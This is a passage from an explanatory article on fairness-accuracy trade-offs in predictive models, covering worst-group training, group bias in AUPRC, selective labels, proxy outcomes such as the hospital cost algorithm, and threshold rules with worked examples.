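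In the main example, a model predicts income in North Dakota from age alone. Age can improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, at −74%. The relative method achieves 57% for both groups.

Han and colleagues count this in favour of their method, but whether it is an advantage depends on what one compares. If the possible improvement for white workers is one unit, it is ten units for non-white workers. Minimax regret leaves both groups about 1.8 units short of their best model. The relative method leaves white workers 0.43 units short and non-white workers 4.3. Someone who cares about the size of the remaining errors could reasonably prefer minimax regret. Han and colleagues say that no single criterion is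 best in every setting.

### What worst-group training costs the average

Kim and colleagues tested worst-group training on TabPFN, a model that predicts outcomes in tables of data by comparing each new case with labelled examples. They retrained 0.016% of the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the group it predicted worst. Instead of true group labels, they used clusters found in the data. One task was to predict whether people in three US states had high incomes.

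| State | Mean group accuracy, before → after | Worst-group accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 78.2% → 78.8% | 59.9% → 70.4% |
| Massachusetts | 83.0% → 80.0% | 77.0% → 70.9% |
| Michigan | 77.7% → 78.9% | 63.5% → 71.9% |
| Average | 79.6% → 79.2% | 66.8% → 71.1% |

On average, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.3 points and mean accuracy fell by 0.4. The entire drop in mean accuracy came from Massachusetts, where worst-group accuracy also fell. On five other datasets, mean accuracy rose by 5.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 24.6.

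These means are not plain accuracy, however. Kim and colleagues formed groups by combining a personal attribute with the outcome, so that high-earning and low-earning women, for example, would be separate groups, and they weighted all the groups equally. Giving people with and without the outcome equal total weight changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, as well as how much each group counts. A false alarm's share of the combined weight of one miss and one false alarm equals the base rate, so misses count for more when the outcome is rare. The same is true on average for AUC with calibrated scores.

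The two averages can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of people have the outcome, and retraining raises recall from 43% to 80% while accuracy among everyone else falls from 97% to 88%. The equally weighted mean rises from 70% to 84%, but plain accuracy falls from 91.6% to 87.2%. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show that worst-group training can greatly help the worst group with little loss in the equally weighted mean, but they don't show how much plain accuracy is lost.

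Earlier results from hospitals were less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used health records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group results, and several versions of Group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these did better than ordinary training, either overall or for any group. In one exception, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients in one task.

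The definition of the groups may explain part of the difference. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by race, sex and age but not by outcome, so a method could not improve its worst-group result merely by catching more positive cases while raising more false alarms. They concluded that helping a poorly served group may require more data about its members or less noisy data. Reweighting provides neither, and it also does little when a flexible model already fits every training case, because no group then has any training loss left to reduce.

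### How the precision-recall curve favours high base rates

Some performance measures favour one group over another even when the groups are the same size. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Many researchers recommend the area under this curve as a better measure than AUC when the outcome is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim does not hold in general, and that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with higher base rates.

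Their argument starts by writing the two measures in similar forms:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)].

Both averages set the threshold t at the score of each person with the outcome in turn. F(t) is the share of all people who score above t, and p is the overall base rate. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, because few people score above a high threshold.

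Suppose a model ranks a person without the outcome just above a person with it, and we swap them. AUC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, but the rise in the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the position. If the pair are first and second, precision at the person with the outcome rises from 1/2 to 1. If they are 100th and 101st, and 20 of the top 101 people have the outcome, it rises only from 20/101 to 20/100. The first swap therefore increases the area about 250 times as much as the second.

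People in a group with a higher base rate tend to have higher scores, so they occupy more of the top places. A developer who chooses models by the precision-recall area therefore gains most by correcting mistakes about that group. McDermott and colleagues prove this for an extreme case with two groups, where the model's scores are perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the single most valuable swap involves two members of the other group approaches 1. The theorem does not establish how strong the effect is for base rates such as 20% and 30%.

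McDermott and colleagues simulated what happens away from the limit, using groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen measure. In a second, more realistic one, they repeatedly tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group and, in the second experiment, made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Each group had only 100 or 200 people, so the 1% group had just one or two people with the outcome.

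They then trained models on four real datasets, with groups defined by sex or race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly than AUC did, though the effect was mild. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the rank correlation between the difference in base rates and the size of this effect was 0.905.

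McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when scarce help must be shared among several groups. They reserve the precision-recall area for settings such as drug discovery, where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern. AUC is not neutral between groups either. Every swap counts equally towards it, but if two equally large groups have base rates of 5% and 1%, five-sixths of the people with the outcome are in the first group, and most of the opportunities to improve AUC are there too.

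### When past decisions determine which outcomes are known

All these weighting schemes require the model's accuracy in each group to be known, but sometimes nobody can measure it for one of the groups. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens with bail. A judge decides whom to release before trial, and the court records whether those released return. Detained defendants have no opportunity to miss a hearing, so nobody knows whether they would have returned. A developer who trains and tests a model on the recorded outcomes is therefore using only people whom judges chose to release, although a court that adopts the model will apply it to all defendants.

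If judges released a share r of defendants,

accuracy = r × A_released + (1 − r) × A_detained.

The reported figure is A_released alone, which gives detained defendants a weight of zero. If judges released 70% of defendants and the model predicts correctly for 80% of them, its accuracy for all defendants could be from 56% to 86%.

Released defendants may also differ from detained ones in ways that are not recorded in the data. Imagine 100 defendants with identical recorded features. After seeing them in court, judges release 60, of whom 12 miss their hearing. If half of the other 40 would also have missed theirs, the true risk for all 100 is 32%, but a model trained on the released defendants will estimate 20%. A court that detains only defendants whose estimated risk is above 25% would release all 100, although their true risk is above that threshold. A test on released defendants would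 not reveal the mistake, because 20% is correct for them.

This also distorts comparisons between groups. If judges were stricter with one group, its released members were selected more carefully, so error rates among them are not comparable with those for the other group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that measuring disparity only among accepted people misses any disparity among those rejected. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it concerns only decisions, which are known for everyone.

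Selective labels are common outside the courts. A bank does not see whether applicants it rejected would have repaid. In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for families that the agency chose to investigate. Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, they have long known that a test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only some patients go on to have a definitive diagnosis. (Outcomes that are recorded but wrong are a separate problem.)

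### Remedies for selective labels

The most common remedies estimate the missing outcomes from the known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model to people with known outcomes and uses its predictions to fill in the missing ones. Lenders call this reject inference. Another method gives more weight to people with known outcomes who resemble those without. If judges release only a quarter of defendants with a certain record, each released defendant with that record counts four times.

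Both methods assume that released and detained people with the same recorded features have the same risk. In the example of the 100 defendants, either method would still give 20%. They also need overlap, meaning that judges released at least some people of every kind, because no weight can make up for a kind of defendant whom judges never release. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data record everything relevant. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference in consumer credit in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

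De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. If experienced staff nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the developer fills in the outcome that their decision implies. This assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a prejudice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of the method in simulations with different assumptions about shared bias. That version performed best in all of them except the one designed to make it fail.

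Another way to address the problem is to compare judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000. A researcher can use the model to pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, imagine detaining them too, and count how many of the remaining 700 missed court. Comparing that number with the stricter judge's record shows whether the model would have chosen better at the same release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction. It allows for judges having information that the data lack, but it requires courts to assign cases to judges more or less at random. It also cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

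A more cautious approach is to report a range. If a researcher assumes only that the 40 detained defendants had a risk between 20% and 50%, the risk for all 100 lies between 20% and 32%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for evaluating models when decision-makers may have acted on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how the choice of assumption affects comparisons of fairness and accuracy. With unrecorded information, the data may only narrow down the possible results, because a single estimate requires both overlap and the assumption that people with the same recorded features have the same risk. A range shows this uncertainty better than a single figure does, but it may be too wide to show which of two models is better.

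The surest remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. A bank can lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, and a hospital can test a random sample of patients doctors would not have tested. This requires no assumption about why earlier staff decided as they did, provided every kind of rejected person has some chance of selection. The bank will lose money when some of these applicants default. To use the same method, a court would have to release some defendants its judges consider dangerous, which few courts would accept.

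## When the recorded outcome is not what the decision is about

Collecting more outcomes helps only if they are the outcomes the decision is about. A hospital that wants to find patients who need care may train its model on patients' medical bills, and an employer that wants good workers may train one on its managers' past hiring decisions. Such a model can predict bills or hiring decisions very accurately and be much less accurate about who needs care or who would work well.

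Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 300 people in need. The records capture all 300 in group A but only 180 in group B, perhaps because people in B see doctors less often. The table compares a model that predicts need perfectly with one that predicts the records perfectly.

| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of need | 300 | 300 | 94% | 100% |
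| Perfect predictor of the records | 300 | 180 | 100% | 94% |

The model that predicts need flags 120 people in B who are recorded as not in need. These count as errors against the records, and they make up 6% of the 2,000 people. The model that predicts the records misses the same 120 people. A developer who replaced it with the model that predicts need would close a 12-point gap in flagging rates and see measured accuracy fall from 100% to 94%. This would look like accuracy lost by making the model fairer, although accuracy about need would have risen by six points.

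Fairness measures calculated from the records can mislead in the same way. Measured against the records, both models have recall of 100% in both groups, so the predictor of the records satisfies equal opportunity, even though its true recall in group B is only 60%. The predictor of need appears to violate equalized odds, because all 120 of its supposed false positives are in B. Adding more records of the same kind would not reveal either mistake.

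### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

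The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score predicted cost in nearly the same way for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score.

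Both results can hold because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in doctors and bias among them. A tool that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

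The study's headline figure comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used each patient's race and actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which the tool did not have. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity at the cut-off, not what a model trained on a better outcome would achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute the figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

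To test replacing cost as the predicted outcome, Obermeyer's team trained three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients in the data held back from training whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

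| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. That group's share of all costs falls by 4.4 percentage points, and its share of all active chronic conditions rises by 4.3. The Society of Actuaries measured performance by cost when it evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, so the fairer model would have looked worse by the industry's usual standard.

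Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A patient must see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, so people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. If so, the true disparity is larger than the study found. Predicting cost is not unreasonable for a programme that aims partly to save money, although the researchers cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall.

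The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers predicted an index combining health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the tool.

Obermeyer discussed how far the rest of health care has changed, a question still unresolved, in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). Regulators now rely more on audits, but Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit can miss a badly chosen objective if it begins after an institution has settled on one. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital tool predicted cost equally well for both groups would have found little wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the outcome, what alternatives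 they considered and why it represents the underlying goal.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites estimates that police are, on average, more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as white suspects. Other estimates of the gap range from 9% to 22%. A model can therefore predict arrests correctly and still overstate a Black defendant's risk of reoffending relative to a white defendant's.

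The same concern applies to the higher rate of reoffending recorded for Black defendants in the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that this outcome covers only two years and assumes that no crime goes uncaught. A court can't check arrests the way a hospital can check spending against blood tests, because convictions also depend on whom the police arrest. Researchers therefore usually have to assume how the records are wrong.

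### How a fairness constraint can recover the truth

One can assume that the groups' true rates are equal. A model that predicts different rates must then be wrong about at least one group, so a fairness constraint could improve its predictions. The constraint does not guarantee an improvement, because a model that flags people at random also treats the groups equally.

Wick and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data based on COMPAS. They generated true labels that were unrelated to group membership, then corrupted some of them to create the biased labels that a developer would see. They trained a series of models with increasingly strong fairness requirements. The fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

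One of the team's methods penalises differences between the groups' average predictions on additional, unlabelled data. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2019 conference objected that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and that the experiments did not analyse real datasets. The simulation shows that correcting the labels can reverse a measured trade-off, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

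Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a constraint recovers the best classifier exactly. Take two groups of 1,000 again, each with 300 people in need, and suppose the features identify those people perfectly. The records are correct for group A but miss 60% of the people in need in group B at random, leaving 120 recorded and 180 unrecorded.

A model trained on these records gives the 300 people in B a risk of 40%. At the 50% threshold that maximizes accuracy, it flags none of them. Equal opportunity rules this out, because recall would be 100% in A and zero in B. Flagging nobody in either group would satisfy the constraint but miss all 300 people in A. Flagging everyone in need in both groups is better, even when measured against the biased records.

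| Rule | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against need |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: flag the 300 in A, nobody in B | 94% | 85% |
| Equal opportunity: flag the 300 in each group | 91% | 100% |
| Flag nobody in either group | 79% | 70% |

Recall in B is the same on the biased records as in reality. Because the records omit people at random, the 120 recorded as in need are a representative sample of the 300 who are in need. A model that finds 80% of the people in need will therefore also find about 80% of those recorded as in need, so the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity when a developer checks it against the flawed data.

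Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the result through thresholds. If the records miss a share ν of the people with the outcome at random, then

recorded risk = (1 − ν) × true risk.

This lowers everyone's score in B but leaves their order unchanged, so a lower threshold for B undoes the damage. With ν = 0.6, a recorded risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 50%. Equal opportunity can lead a developer to a suitable threshold without knowing ν. (An agency that already used a threshold of 30% for everyone, because it considered misses worse than false alarms, would have flagged all 300 people in B anyway.)

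Blum and Stangl's full model also lets people disappear from the data. Group B makes up a share r of the population. The best possible classifier flags the same share of each group and is wrong about a share η of each, with its mistakes falling at random, so the groups have equal true base rates. The data for A are accurate. In B, people with the outcome stay in the data with probability β₁ and people without it with probability β₀. The records then show a share ν of the remaining people with the outcome as not having it. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

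(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than flagging nobody would, and the second that it makes fewer than flagging everybody would. Both always hold if B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, however bad the records for B are. This is because flagging nobody or everybody would cause too many errors in the larger, well-recorded group.

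When the conditions fail, the constraint can make decisions worse. Suppose nobody is missing from the data, the groups are equally large, η is 0.3 and ν is 0.6. The first expression is then −0.02, and the model that best satisfies equal opportunity on the records flags nobody in either group. An unconstrained model would at least have made the right decisions for A.

Other fairness criteria behave differently, even when the true rates are equal. In the example with 300 people in need in each group, the best classifier appears to violate equalized odds. The 180 people in B whose need the records missed are counted as false positives, so the false positive rate is about 20% in B and zero in A. A developer who enforced equalized odds on these records would have to reject the best classifier.

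Demographic parity fails when people with the outcome are missing from group B's data, because the best classifier then flags a smaller share of the people who remain. Blum and Stangl say it has similar problems when the labels are wrong. But if nobody is missing, the best classifier still flags 30% of each group, and in the example demographic parity leads to the same correct answer as equal opportunity. Which constraint works depends on how the data became biased, and a developer may not know that.

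### When the same constraint lowers true accuracy

The records may miss some kinds of people more than others, although it is convenient to assume that their errors are random. In the first example of this section, a model could predict the records perfectly only because its features revealed whose need had gone unrecorded, perhaps people who live far from a clinic. Requiring equal opportunity then changes nothing, because the model already has 100% recall in both groups when measured against the records.

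Demographic parity would make the model flag another 120 people in B, but not necessarily the right ones. If it picked them at random from the 820 people it had not flagged, it would find only about 18 of the 120 people in need it had missed. Accuracy in predicting need would fall from 94% to about 90%, even though the groups are in equal need. Adding 120 people raises accuracy only if more than half of them are in need. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that correcting the hospital tool's overall rates is not enough, because the labels of the right patients have to change.

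The assumption of equal true rates matters just as much. Suppose the records show 300 people in need in A and 180 in B, and a developer considers flagging 300 in each group. If B really has 300 people in need and the model can identify them, accuracy rises from 94% to 100%. If the records are right, accuracy falls from 100% to 94%. If B has 240 people in need, accuracy is 97% whether the developer flags 180 or 300 people in B. The records are the same in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case applies.

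Equal opportunity has the same weakness. Suppose the records are accurate and the best classifier flags 300 of 1,000 people in A and 180 of 1,000 in B. In each group, it is wrong about 10% of the people it flags and 10% of those it doesn't. It then correctly flags 270 of the 340 people with the outcome in A, or 79%, and 162 of 244 in B, or 66%, so it violates equal opportunity. Equalising recall with the smallest loss of accuracy means no longer flagging about 49 high-risk people in A, which reduces true accuracy across both groups from 90% to 88% and helps nobody in B.

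Blum and Stangl acknowledge that assuming equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for some alleged crimes, where studies have found that groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. Wick and colleagues say that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ.

Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the other assumptions. They prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting, and that recovery can also work when some people are harder to predict than others. For an arbitrary population, they let the model leave uncertain cases undecided and prove that recovery works for the rest, provided the best classifier of this kind already satisfies equal opportunity. They also study bias that builds up, as when data pass through several flawed stages. If each stage can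 lose some of the disadvantaged group's members who lack the outcome, the method works only up to a certain number of stages.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume a different kind of bias, in which the labels are right but the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. This makes it harder to tell apart people in that group with and without the outcome, which creates a trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity in the observed data. They prove that a fair classifier that falls short of the best accuracy on those data is the most accurate one for some "ideal" population, where there is no such trade-off.

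The theorem shows that such a population is mathematically possible, not that the people affected by the model belong to one. A developer would need separate evidence that the ideal data describe what better measurement of those people would show. Without that evidence, the theorem is no reason to expect a fair model to make fewer mistakes about them.

### Is the general trade-off a myth?

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because recorded outcomes can differ from the real objectives of a decision. Models need measurable outcomes, but what decision-makers care about, such as whether an applicant will be a good employee, often cannot be measured directly. Accuracy figures therefore show how well a model predicts a proxy. If the proxy is biased, a fairness requirement can lower measured accuracy while bringing decisions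 closer to the real objective.

He adds that many definitions of fairness are based on accuracy, and that developers can often choose among several equally accurate models. He accepts that trade-offs sometimes exist, but only when the fairness definition does not incorporate accuracy and the recorded outcome is unbiased and closely tracks the real objective.

Cofone's example is a model that detects skin cancer from images, trained on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Requiring the model to flag the same share of each group would therefore cause unnecessary biopsies among darker-skinned patients, missed cancers among lighter-skinned patients, or both. He considers such cases uncommon.

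His argument provides a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy. It also shows why a fall in measured accuracy does not prove that fairness made the predictions less accurate. But his three conditions are too narrow, because a trade-off can exist even when any one of them fails.

Fairness can conflict with accuracy even when the fairness definition uses error rates. Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal but not low, so a model that makes the wrong decision 40% of the time in both groups can satisfy it. In the example where equal opportunity reduced accuracy from 90% to 88%, the fairness definition used recall and the records were accurate. Cofone's first condition would wrongly rule out that trade-off.

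Noisy records do not remove a trade-off either. Suppose the records are wrong for a share e of people, at random and equally often in every group. If a model's true accuracy is a, its expected measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

When 20% of records are wrong, a true accuracy loss of five points appears as a loss of three. The less accurate model still scores lower, but by less than it should.

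Bias in the records makes a gain from fairness possible but not certain. The constraint may select the wrong people, as in the example where accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. Cofone notes that a fairness adjustment can also correct too little or too much, depending on whether it is smaller or larger than the bias in the outcome.

It is also unclear how rare well-measured outcomes are. Banks know whether their borrowers repaid, and courts know whether the defendants they released returned to court. Cofone cites credit scoring as another possible case, saying that equal approval rates could increase defaults if the model relies on financial indicators that strongly predict repayment. For outcomes like these, the difference between the recorded outcome and the real objective may be too small to explain away a measured loss.

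Cofone would require anyone who claims a trade-off is inevitable in a particular setting to show that his conditions hold there. That is reasonable, but claims that fairness improves accuracy need evidence too. Someone who makes such a claim should show that the records understate the outcome more in one group, estimate by how much, and check that the model finds the people the records miss. A hospital could do this by examining a random sample of patients from each group, including those who rarely see a doctor.

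## Why a fairness requirement can lower accuracy

Even when the records are accurate and measure the right thing, a fairness requirement can lower accuracy, because it rules out some of the decision rules a developer could otherwise use. If the most accurate rule meets the requirement, the developer loses nothing. If it doesn't, the developer has to use the best rule that does. In general,

best accuracy among the fair rules ≤ best accuracy among all rules.

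As Menon and Williamson put it in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), "demanding more fairness can never improve performance".

This inequality is certain, but it allows a loss of zero and does not indicate how large a loss might be. It also holds only when both sides use the same accuracy measure and the same data, whereas developers fit a model to one sample and apply it to new people. Suppose an unconstrained search finds a model that classifies 91% of the training cases correctly, and a constrained search finds one that classifies 90% correctly. On new applicants, the first model could score 85% and the second 86%, if the first had learned more of the sample's quirks. If a fairer model beats an older one in practice, that is consistent with the inequality and shows that the older model was not the best one available.

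### Why the best rules use thresholds

To find the size of the loss, we need to know the best rules. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived them for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. They used constrained optimisation, which means finding the best option among those that satisfy a condition. In their model, the court aims to prevent violent crime, but each detention also does harm c, measured in violent crimes. Detaining a person with true risk s therefore gains s − c on average, so with no fairness requirement the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their group. Here c plays the same role as the error price, because flagging a person changes expected regret by c − s.

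Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most violent crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group. The risk threshold for detention therefore differs between groups if one has a larger share of high-risk people.

Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a risk threshold for each group. Suppose a court detains some people in a group with a risk of 20% and releases others in the same group with a risk of 60%. Each detainee with a risk of 20% adds 0.8 false positives on average, and each with a risk of 60% adds 0.4. The court could therefore release one person at 20% and detain two at 60% without changing the group's expected false positives. On average, this would prevent 1.2 crimes instead of 0.2. The court can make a similar swap whenever a rule detains lower-risk people and releases higher-risk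 people in the same group, so the best rule must use a threshold within each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the best unconstrained rule, which applies a common threshold to everyone, is unique if risk varies continuously. If that rule violates the fairness criterion, every rule that satisfies the criterion is strictly worse by the court's own measure.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give explicit formulas for the thresholds, including those for partial fairness. One can derive the formula for demographic parity by charging a penalty λ for the gap between the groups' flagging rates. Suppose A is the group with the higher rate and makes up a share w_A of N people. Flagging one more person in A changes average regret by (c − s)/N and widens the gap by 1/(w_A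 × N), so it is worthwhile only if s − c exceeds λ/w_A. Flagging one more person in B narrows the gap. The best rule therefore uses

threshold for A = c + λ/w_A, and threshold for B = c − λ/w_B.

Raising λ from zero until the gap closes produces the whole fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of results where improving either fairness or accuracy worsens the other. The formula also moves the smaller group's threshold further. If A makes up 90% of the population, B's threshold moves nine times as far as A's, because a one-point change in B's rate affects fewer people. For equal opportunity, the penalty multiplies the threshold instead of adding to it.

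Some fairness criteria can favour weaker applicants over stronger ones. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in group A, half with a 90% chance of repaying and half with a 60% chance, and 1,000 applicants in group B, all with a 60% chance. Lending is worthwhile above 50%. If the bank must have equal precision, meaning that borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate, it can lend to B only by refusing A's best applicants and lending to the weaker ones. Refusing everyone in B would cost the bank more. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a wide range of fairness measures the best rules use a cut-off in each group, but that under some measures the rule selects the people below the cut-off.

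### A worked example

Suppose two groups are equally large. True risks in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those in group B from 0 to 0.6, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. The two kinds of error are equally bad, so c is 0.5.

With no fairness requirement, the most accurate rule flags everyone with a risk of at least 0.5, which is 50% of A and 16.7% of B. Flagging a person with risk s is correct with probability s, and not flagging them is correct with probability 1 − s. Averaging these probabilities gives an accuracy of 75% in A, 71.7% in B and 73.3% overall.

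Since the groups are the same size, the best way to reach demographic parity is to raise A's threshold and lower B's by the same amount, d. The flagging rates are then 0.5 − d in A and (0.1 + d)/0.6 in B, which are equal when d is 0.125. A's threshold becomes 0.625 and B's becomes 0.375, and the rule flags 37.5% of each group.

The new rule stops flagging people in A with risks between 0.5 and 0.625 and starts flagging people in B with risks between 0.375 and 0.5. These people make up one-sixth of the population. The new decision is less likely to be right than the old one for each of them, by 12.5 percentage points on average. Accuracy therefore falls by one-sixth of 12.5 points, or about 2.1 points, to 71.25%.

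The table adds the best rule with equal false positive rates. Each pair of figures gives A first and B second.

| Requirement | Thresholds | Flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 50.0%, 16.7% | 75.0%, 30.6% | 25.0%, 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.57, 0.44 | 43.2%, 27.2% | 67.8%, 47.0% | 18.7%, 18.7% | 72.8% |
| Demographic parity | 0.625, 0.375 | 37.5%, 37.5% | 60.9%, 60.9% | 14.1%, 27.5% | 71.25% |

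Equal false positive rates cost about 0.6 points of accuracy, roughly a quarter as much as demographic parity. Demographic parity also reverses the gap in false positive rates. Under the common threshold, people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged in A as in B, and under parity they are about twice as likely to be flagged in B. (Demographic parity produces equal recall here only because B's risks are a scaled-down copy of A's.)

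### Why the first steps cost least

An agency may decide to close only part of the gap. The next table shows the most accurate rule at each stage.

| Gap in flagging rates | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accuracy | Cost of this step, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 points | 0.500 | 0.500 | 73.3% | – |
| 25.0 points | 0.531 | 0.469 | 73.2% | 0.13 |
| 16.7 points | 0.563 | 0.438 | 72.8% | 0.39 |
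| 8.3 points | 0.594 | 0.406 | 72.2% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 71.25% | 0.91 |

Closing half the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, a quarter of the loss from closing all of it. Closing the last quarter of the gap loses seven times as much accuracy as closing the first quarter, because the best rule starts by reversing decisions about people whose risk is close to 50%. A decision about someone with a risk of 51% is almost as likely to be wrong as right, so reversing it hardly affects accuracy. As the thresholds move apart, the rule also reverses decisions about people whose risk is further from 50%, and each of these reversals loses more accuracy. The number of reversals and the average loss from each both grow in proportion to the reduction in the gap, so the total loss grows with its square. If the gap falls by x, accuracy falls by 3x²/16.

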